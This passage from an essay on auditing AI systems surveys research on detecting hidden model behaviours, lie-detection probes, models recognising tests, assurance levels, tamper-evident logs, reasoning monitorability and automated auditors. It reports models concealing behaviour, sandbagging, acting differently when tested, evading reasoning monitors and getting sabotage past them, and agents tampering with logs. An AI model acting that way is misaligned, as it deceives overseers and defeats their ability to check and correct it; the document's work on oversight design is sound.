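Sheshadri and colleagues' own results are less favourable to white-box access. They built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. A black-box tool performed best, raising this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many fragments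 of text, had the model being investigated continue them, and gave the agent the results.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were easier to audit, but they made the agent slightly worse on models that had been more thoroughly trained not to confess. One reason is that the agent often could not turn a clue into a hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool picked up signs of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and puzzles.

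That looks more like a problem with the agent than with access. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human experts or stronger models may use internal evidence better. The winning black-box tool needed more than a chat window, since it had the model continue raw text without the usual division into user and assistant. An audit law that guaranteed black-box access through the company's ordinary product could exclude that tool.

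Permission to modify a model may be more useful to an auditor than permission to look inside it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a game to study models that conceal their abilities. It found that access to internals helped but was not enough, and that permission to train the models helped most.

### Trading access for data and computing power

These experiments each compare a few combinations of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) varies access step by step, along with the number of queries the auditor can make and the computing power available. Companies resist giving access, so it would be useful to know whether an auditor could make up for less of it with more queries or computing power.

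The researchers simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see and produces a verdict. They train the probe on examples with known answers, then score it on new ones. They repeat this 64 times, with different random choices, for every combination of access, queries and probe size (their measure of computing power). The lowest level of access gives the probe the system's final answer. The next level adds the system's raw score or word probabilities. Later levels add its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

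The researchers can then draw a line, like a contour on a map, through the combinations of query count and access depth that score equally well. If the line runs from few queries with deep access to many queries with shallow access, an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra queries never improve the score, they can't make up for shallower access.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a system's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring filter selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and measured the probe's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true values. If a probe estimates gaps of 0.12 and 0.17 when the true gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, its errors are 0.02 and 0.03, and its mean absolute error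 is 0.025.

More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a property of a system's outputs, so an auditor could estimate it without a probe, by counting how many applicants the filter selects from each group. If *n* applicants are split evenly between two groups and the filter selects about half of each, the standard error of the measured gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1/√*n*. That is 0.10 for 100 applicants and 0.01 for 10,000. For measuring this gap, access to the filter's internals would not make up for a limit of 100 queries.

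Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers. In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the system on a different input and reports that result. A vendor could hide a biased filter by returning a man's result whenever the auditor submits a woman's application. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the answer without changing how confident the classifier appeared.

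The probe was scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe had access only to the classifier's final answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69. At that level the probe would still miss many swapped answers, though the average includes probes with very few queries. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100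 per classifier.

A simpler remedy for this kind of cheating may be to have the auditor run the system, perhaps in a secure room. The developer can swap answers only because it runs the queries. It could still supply the wrong system, so the auditor would also have to check that the model under test is the one customers use.

The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers used an existing set of conversations in which the model had to say whether a statement was true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had those instructions and got a statement wrong that it got right without them. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

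| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

A single hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than thirty times as many transcripts. Further layers added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so the auditor would gain little for this task by demanding the entire model. Full access helped much more with Mistral's model, where the probe scored only 0.78 from the text of replies alone, than with Google's Gemma, where it scored 0.91.

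These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With all the data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train the probe to 0.67 on new kinds, such as denying knowledge of an answer when a user states a harmful purpose. On one kind, the probe did no better than chance for two of the models. Adding transcripts often lowered these scores slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor does not know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how such a detector would perform in practice.

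Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be right. An auditor could use it to decide which conversations to read, but not to accuse a company.

The study has other limits. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny, with five input features and artificial data, and the transcripts in the lie-detection task came from a benchmark rather than from real use. The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, judged on the test data, so the results look better than an auditor could expect from a single attempt. But a better method than the probe might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did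 not test access to training data, documents or staff.

The law should not adopt their exact exchange rates, but their broader recommendation, that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, is much easier to accept. It also shows why Casper and colleagues do not really contradict Cen and Alur, since black-box access can be the minimum for any auditor and enough for many fairness checks, but far too little for detecting a developer who cheats.

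### Models that recognise tests

Black-box testing relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use. That assumption is becoming harder to defend for frontier models, because they can often distinguish a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

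There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A tester who relied on the original 13.2 per cent figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to run the experiment, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

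An auditor needs more than a model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned being in a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while its activations suggested unspoken recognition in 6.5 per cent. Krywko reported a finding by Transluce, a non-profit lab, that frontier models adjust their behaviour to who they think is asking. The effects were small on average, but employees of AI labs tended to get more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

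Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's output often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (company documentation, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the following:

- the model's raw reasoning
- permission to fine-tune it
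- versions with weaker safeguards
- its intermediate activations
- any tool the developer uses to make the model treat a test as real

The last of these suppresses the activity inside the model that goes with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research also asks for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get the same access as the company's own, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Parity seems the most useful of these demands for a lawmaker, because the rule would cover new techniques without being rewritten. But a company that never looks inside its own models would not have to let outsiders do so, so a mandate would also need to set a minimum level of access.

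Apollo Research tests models for deception and would benefit from better access, but the evidence supports its argument. A clean black-box result is less informative when a model can recognise tests, and the available ways of correcting for this need access that black-box testers lack. These corrections may not always work. A probe for detecting test recognition could fail on unfamiliar cases, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detector did, and suppressing one kind of internal activity may also change other behaviour.

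Auditors could also study what the model did in real use instead of relying on tests. Chiodo favours sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, though saying so does not help a regulator with a limited budget. Records of use can expose a model that behaves well only in tests, and tests can expose a danger before anyone gets hurt.

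### The four AI Assurance Levels

How far readers can trust an audit report depends only partly on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues designed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels combine access with time, scope and the auditor's independence. The costs below are their very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss | Cost |
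|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box, with the model's reasoning and some documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box, with internal records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its release rules | Secret training runs; faults in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
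| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

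The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 audit is meant to convince even a reader who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They reported in January 2026 that some recent assessments had reached AAL-1. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit the scale. It drew on staff interviews and detailed internal records, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it lasted six days and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

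AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for three reasons. The first is that auditors can easily study a model the company hands over, but it is very hard to prove that there isn't another one. They could also miss an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switching off a safety feature with a small change to the code. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, so auditors could look for unexplained use. Researchers are developing ways to prove what a company's chips were doing, but these do not yet work reliably at the scale of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers, which needs no new technology.

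Secrecy is another obstacle, since the most revealing evidence is often the most sensitive. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove a claim about a model without revealing it, but they still take too much computing power to use on the largest models.

Companies also keep changing their systems, so an audit can be out of date within a day. The higher levels therefore require monitoring that detects important changes as they happen. Embedded evaluators are one way to provide it, and the METR team inside Anthropic is a step in this direction. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, a multi-year engagement and payment from someone other than the audited company.

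In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they stressed that these dates were uncertain. Until then, an auditor can report that a frontier developer's safety claims match the evidence the developer provided, but cannot rule out that it hid important evidence.

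## What must be built into a system so that outsiders can inspect it

Developers have to build transparency into a system's architecture before an auditor arrives. What they should build depends on what the auditor has to examine, usually the whole application.

### Why inspectors need the whole application

Suppose now that the model in Trestman's medical planning tool omits a follow-up visit from 5 per cent of the treatment plans it drafts, which makes those plans cheaper than any complete one. The software requests 100 drafts for each patient and picks the cheapest. The chance that all 100 include the visit is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the software picks a plan without the visit for about 99.4 per cent of patients. An auditor who tests only the model will find that it includes the visit in 95 per cent of drafts, even though almost no patient gets one.

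It doesn't take 100 drafts to cause the problem. With 14, a patient is already more likely than not to lose the visit.

This calculation assumes that each draft has the same independent chance of omitting the visit. If the model instead always omitted it for one patient in 20 and never for anyone else, asking for 100 drafts would change nothing, and those patients would go without the visit. A test that took one draft per patient could not distinguish these two models, so the auditor has to run the application to get several drafts for each patient.

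Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake, judging a whole system by one of its parts, an abstraction error. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by sorting checks into four groups: data, model, processes and final product. The planning tool could pass every check on its data and model and still fail as a product.

A black-box test of the whole application would catch the fault quickly if the tester thought to look for follow-up visits. Twenty invented patients would probably be enough. But the test would not explain the fault, date it or identify the patients it had affected. For that, an auditor needs things that the developer has to build in advance:

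| What the developer builds | What it would show about the planning tool |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers | When the number of drafts or the selection rule last changed |
| Event log | The software made 100 drafts for each patient and chose the cheapest |
| Replayable test environment | With one draft per patient instead of 100, omissions fall from 99.4 to 5 per cent |
| Reasoning records | Perhaps sensible medical reasons for each draft, but none for the choice between them |
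| Interface to activations | Perhaps a clue to why some drafts omit the visit, but nothing about the selection rule |
| Records of training data and changes | Perhaps where the model picked up the habit of omitting the visit |
| Continuous monitoring | A collapse in the share of patients who get a follow-up |

An outside inspector would be able to settle the matter in an afternoon with the log and the test environment. The model's reasoning and activations are nearly useless here, even though they sound like the deepest kinds of access.

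### Version identifiers

A product name does not identify which version of a model was used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from those published at launch. Similarly, an auditor who knows only the name of the model a hospital uses cannot tell which version was used for each patient.

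Every version of the model, the prompts, the tools and the surrounding code needs its own fixed identifier, stored with the record of each run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this to a developer's claim that the agent in use is the one it documented. The auditor compares the identifiers in the run's record with those in the documentation, including the identifiers of controls such as an approval step. For the planning tool, the number of drafts and the selection rule need identifiers too. Otherwise, a vendor could greatly change the product by raising the number of drafts from 1 to 100 without changing any identifier.

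Version identifiers are easy to produce. Keeping the old versions in working order is harder, but without them the auditor can name the system and not run it. Identifiers can also be wrong. A vendor that rents its model from another company usually can't examine the weights and must trust the supplier's version name. Official templates may not help much yet. Zhao notes that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

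### Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed

An event log should let an auditor reconstruct what happened, including what the system tried and abandoned. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the rules. In the planning tool, the 99 discarded drafts matter for the same reason. Keeping them takes little storage. If each draft takes up 12 kilobytes, all the drafts for 10,000 patients would fit in 12 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

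Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action:

- what the model proposed
- which rules the software checked
- who approved the action
- what the software ran
- what changed as a result
- which information the agent had used
- which version of the code was running
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action

Separate fields make a log much easier to search. When researchers searched for particular safety checks, about 1 per cent of the results from an ordinary text log were relevant, compared with all of the results from a log with separate fields.

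A log is weak evidence if the company can quietly edit it, and hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, builds its log as follows:

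1. The software gives each new entry a number, one higher than the last.
2. It takes the previous entry's hash, the new number and the new entry's contents, and calculates a single hash from all three.
3. It stores this hash with the entry and uses it again when it calculates the next one.
4. To check the log, an auditor starts at the beginning, repeats every calculation and looks for the first result that doesn't match.

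The hash of entry *n* is *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, *cₙ*), where *cₙ* is the entry's contents and H is the standard calculation.

Suppose entry 40 records that the planning tool made 100 drafts, and the vendor later changes the number to 1. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches its contents. If the vendor recalculates that hash, entry 41 stops matching, because its hash depended on the old one. To hide the change, the vendor must rewrite every entry from 40 onwards.

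A vendor that controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, probably within seconds, and the new chain will pass the check. The vendor therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Once an outsider holds the hash of entry 1,000, the vendor can't rewrite anything before it without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services, public logs and blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) as places to deposit a hash, and points out that a log kept entirely by its operator still requires people to trust the operator. The vendor can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit, so daily deposits give much better protection than annual ones.

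All of this adds little delay, storage or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per event, mostly on artificial workloads. Depositing hashes on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A separate design by Nian and colleagues, which also checks each action before it happens, had a typical delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second. Both delays are too short to notice next to the time a language model takes to answer.

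Privacy is a more serious objection, because a permanent log of treatment plans permanently stores medical records. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by calculating its hashes from fingerprints of the sensitive contents, so the operator can later erase the contents and the chain still passes the check. The auditor loses the erased details but can still establish that the software made a decision and what the decision was.

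### Why one honest-looking log is not enough

Hash chaining proves that nobody changed a log entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything it did. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to a harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and records what happens. They then made the harness write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and recorded a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

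A system's records can be false even when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the record lacked actions that the model had requested. When the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. The remaining entries looked complete and orderly. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

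One way to check the record kept by an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, is to compare it with a second record written independently. An agent has to send messages to a model and act on its surroundings, so researchers placed an independent ledger at those two points. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record showed which events the harness had left out and which it had made up. In one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

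Zhao proves that some such independent evidence is necessary. If an agent could break a rule without leaving any trace in the records that others keep, those records look the same whether or not it did, and no one can honestly conclude that it obeyed. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, passes every check and contains three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. Because people could have used the same account, the auditor can't establish who sent the fourth email and has to report that the question is undecidable.

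A single violation is much easier to prove. In the same case, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm another email, but the complete log from the separate server that issues permissions contains no permission for that email. Under the firm's written policy, a click in the agent's own chat window does not count, so this one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to a permission.

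In the medical case, the model's supplier may already hold the second record. If the vendor's log contains one draft per patient but the supplier billed for 100, the auditor knows to look for drafts missing from the log. Zhao would accept a gateway run by a different team at the same firm. That would probably catch a careless team, but managers who want to deceive an auditor control both teams. For the most dangerous systems, someone outside the company should therefore keep the second record. Outside records matter more as agents improve, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack themselves tried to tamper with logs.

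### Replayable test environments

An auditor needs logs to see what happened and a replayable test environment to see what would have happened if something had been different. This environment is a working copy of the application, with the same versions and settings, that uses invented patients and simulated tools in place of real ones.

An auditor can usefully replay a run in two ways. The first is to feed the recorded drafts back into the software and see which plan it chooses. Ordinary software should make the same choice every time, so this checks the selection rule exactly and costs almost nothing. The second is to run the model again. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the new drafts will differ and the auditor has to compare rates. Generating 100 drafts for each of 200 patients would take 20,000 calls to the model, which may be expensive, but it would show whether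 the omissions are independent or concentrated in certain patients.

Results can be reproduced exactly when no live model is involved. Zhao fixed the version of every piece of software in a small benchmark, and a script then reproduced its published output byte for byte. Reproducing the behaviour of frontier models is much harder. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

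A law could require developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident until investigators have finished with it. When investigators replay the incident on the preserved model, it may recognise the replay as a test. The preserved copy may also differ from the product, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the system they test is the one customers use.

### Reasoning records and whether to believe them

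Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. Auditors can inspect it only if the developer keeps the raw text and lets them read it. This can be very informative. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

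But written reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can fail to, each of which needs a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then invents a justification. A tester can slip a hint into the question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.
- The model needs the extra steps of writing in order to work out the answer, but the words don't describe the working. A tester can alter or delete parts of the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.
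- The model hides information in its choice of words. A tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model then does worse.

No single test catches all three. Reasoning can also mislead without being false. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out important factors. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that researchers know this happens but still struggle to predict when. It also cites evidence that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. Reasoning records are therefore worth reading, but an auditor can't assume they are accurate and complete.

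Records of a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. Telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage from the system card that Gizmodo quoted. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes, and most of this evidence comes from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors. Still, the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

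Other developers report milder versions of the problem. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman want every frontier developer to publish the same five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the model's basic design
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how well it matches the model's real computation
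- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the reasoning adds to what a monitor could learn from actions alone

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some, but not all, of these five. Outside access to the design matters because a model that did most of its thinking without words could produce tidy, harmless text that had little to do with that thinking.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave models' reasoning out of their log, partly because its form varies between models and partly because suppliers may forbid customers to record it. That seems too strict for high-risk systems, since a written plan to deceive someone is about the best evidence an auditor could find. Auditors should treat incriminating reasoning as strong grounds for suspicion, but innocent reasoning as only weak evidence of innocence, which gets weaker as models learn to control what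 they write.

### What a model's weights cannot tell an inspector

An interface to activations lets an auditor send a model any input and read the resulting activations. Building one takes engineering and computing power, and the developer has to secure it well. Auditors can then train probes like Goyal and colleagues' lie detector, though these probes may also fail on unfamiliar cases.

Nobody can currently read a model's reasons from its weights. A competent programmer could find and understand the line of code that makes the planning tool choose the cheapest plan, but no such line makes the model leave the follow-up visit out of 5 per cent of drafts. That rate emerges from billions of numbers, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. Researchers can find patterns of activity associated with a concept and change them to see what happens, but this produces experimental findings with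 error rates rather than a readable list of the model's rules.

Developers cannot show why a present-day model gave a particular answer. If a law required them to, they would probably comply by supplying a plausible explanation, perhaps one that the model wrote itself. It would be better to require readable code and records for everything around the model, and the means to run experiments on the model itself, all of which developers can supply.

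### Records of training data and changes

An auditor may have to examine how a model was trained to find out why it behaves as it does, because the weights don't show this. The developer would keep a record of the datasets it used, where they came from, what it removed from them and how it later changed the model. It would also keep the data in a form that auditors can search. If 5 per cent of the treatment plans in the training data lacked a follow-up visit, those plans would be a plausible source of the model's omissions.

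METR wants investigators to be able to run AI classifiers over training data, for example to count how often behaviour like that in an incident had already occurred during training. For deeper investigations it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the data and study how the resulting model behaves. A classifier search can only raise a suspicion, which an ablation can then test. But ablation means repeating at least some of the training, which is affordable for a small hiring filter and very expensive for a frontier model. For a frontier model, investigators would probably have to test a smaller model and hope that the result carried over.

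Keeping the list takes little work by comparison, though it is easy to leave something off. The list also covers only the model's share of the problem. With perfect training records, outsiders might learn why 5 per cent of drafts omit the visit, but not why 99.4 per cent of patients go without one.

### When an old audit stops counting

If an auditor approves the planning tool when it makes one draft per patient, and the vendor raises the number to 100 a month later, the certificate no longer accurately describes the product. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A significant change to any of them would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. If the system has version identifiers, software can do most of the checking by comparing the current identifiers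 with those on the certificate.

A system's behaviour can change while every identifier stays the same. If follow-up visits used to cost the hospital nothing, selecting the cheapest plan would have done no harm, because dropping a visit saved no money. A new price list could then make plans without a visit the cheapest, even though nobody had changed the software. To catch this, the monitor has to track results as well as versions. If the auditor found that 5 per cent of patients missed a visit, the chance of five or more of the next 20 missing one at that rate would be about 0.3 per cent. A monitor that raised an alarm after five such omissions would catch the new fault almost immediately.

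Brundage and colleagues would limit continuous automated monitoring to the parts that change fastest, such as settings and user behaviour. They would review slower-moving things, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year, and again after a major release or an incident.

Deciding which changes matter is the hard part, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement yet. If correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt cancels the certificate, a vendor that updates its product every week will never have a valid one. But exempting small prompt changes may let through a single added sentence that tells the model to save money. A sensible compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests automatically after every change and call the auditor back only when the results change by more than an agreed amount.

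### Automated auditors

A hospital that generates 100 drafts for each of 10,000 patients produces a million plans, far more than any team of human inspectors will read. This is the best argument for Trestman's watchbots. An automated auditor tests for a possible fault, checks the result and tries again. Trestman also wants watchbots to compare developers' expected results with the actual ones. A watchbot that could read the planning tool's code and count its drafts would probably find the fault in minutes.

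The AI agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was better at finding hidden behaviour in models that had learned it from artificial documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations. Auditors of a real product won't know how a fault got into the model, so they can't tell which success rate to expect.

Dai and colleagues tested three AI models as readers of agents' records. The models correctly identified the software fault that an agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, but they were much worse at detecting altered records. The best model flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of clean ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of altered records, but also flagged 42 per cent of clean ones. Human readers did no better, flagging 37 per cent of altered records and 10 per cent of clean ones by majority vote. All three models also overstated, by 18 to 55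 percentage points, how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

Newer models would probably do better, but no reader can recover a message that the log never contained. The comparison that caught 64 of 66 alterations needed no such judgement, only fixed rules for matching two records. This suggests that simple programs should check whether records match, hashes are correct and required approvals exist, while AI agents should read code, suggest what might have gone wrong and design tests. Each of the agents' findings should point to a record that someone else can check.

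The watchbots also need auditing, which Trestman would address by making them open-source. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that whatever judges an AI system must sit outside it, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. The judging layer would be connected to the system while it runs, and the layer's own decisions would be open to inspection.

If a watchbot's code is open, a company can read it and tune its product to pass, a problem that Trestman's draft does not resolve. Publishing the code but keeping the test cases secret would help. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' tests or train on them without permission. Regulators could also test the watchbots on systems with planted faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their agent, and publish how many faults the watchbots find. Using watchbots built on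 different companies' models would reduce the risk that they all miss the same fault.

Trestman also asks what should happen when no watchbot is available, and whether an attacker could shut down a service by overwhelming its watchbots, but answers neither question. Requiring the service to stop whenever its watchbot does would give attackers an easy new target and could leave patients without treatment plans. But if the service may always continue, a company with something to hide has a reason to let its watchbot break down.

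Whether the service should stop should depend on whether the watchbot or the logging has failed. If the watchbot fails but the logs keep running, it can review them later, and in most cases the service can safely continue for a while. If the logging fails, the evidence is permanently lost, so a high-risk system should stop taking consequential actions until logging works again. The hospital could have its doctors write the plans in the meantime. Some actions are too dangerous to check only afterwards, and for those the service should stop if either one fails. OpenAI took a similar approach internally with GPT-6 Astra, pausing any work with the model that did not yet meet its new safeguards, which included monitoring.

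## Giving access without exposing secrets

An auditor with deep access to an AI system sees material that could do harm if it leaked. A thief who had a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards. A rival that learned how a developer trained the model could skip a lot of expensive research. The medical planning tool's logs contain patients' records, and a report on how to get past a safeguard could teach others to do it. Every auditor's password also gives attackers another way in. But auditors who saw only what nobody could misuse would learn little more than the public does.

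Outside access has already led to leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone then put the full model, including its weights, on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of data. An AI developer that admits five auditing firms depends on the security of all five. If each firm has a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in in a given year, the chance of a break-in at one or more of them is nearly 10 per cent.

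Developers can reduce these risks with methods that range from locked rooms to cryptographic proofs. The simpler methods mostly require trusting people, and the more advanced ones require trusting machines and software.

### Supervised work on the developer's premises

The simplest method is to have auditors work at the developer's site. The auditing firm names a small team, whose members disclose their financial ties and sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer gives them a room and computers that cannot send files out. The auditors read records, run tests and question staff, and the developer checks their notes before they leave.

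Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. This is a much weaker option, because the auditor has to trust whoever chose and instructed the AI system.

On-site work needs no new technology and doesn't make the model more expensive to run. It mainly takes people's time and some computing. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The auditors have to trust the company to show them everything relevant, and the company has to trust the auditors to be discreet, because no agreement can make someone forget a training method. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, which would at least make their knowledge more dated by the time a rival could hire them.

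A confidentiality agreement that covers everything the auditors learn prevents them from warning anyone when they find a serious danger. A law that requires inspection should therefore override any clause that stops an auditor from reporting such a danger to the authorities.

### A restricted interface

With a restricted interface, the auditor can work from anywhere while the model stays on the developer's machines:

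1. The developer creates an account that permits a fixed list of operations, such as querying the model, fine-tuning a copy or reading activations.
2. The auditor logs in with a physical security key and sends commands.
3. The developer's machines carry out the commands and return the results, up to a size limit.
4. The account expires automatically when the audit ends.

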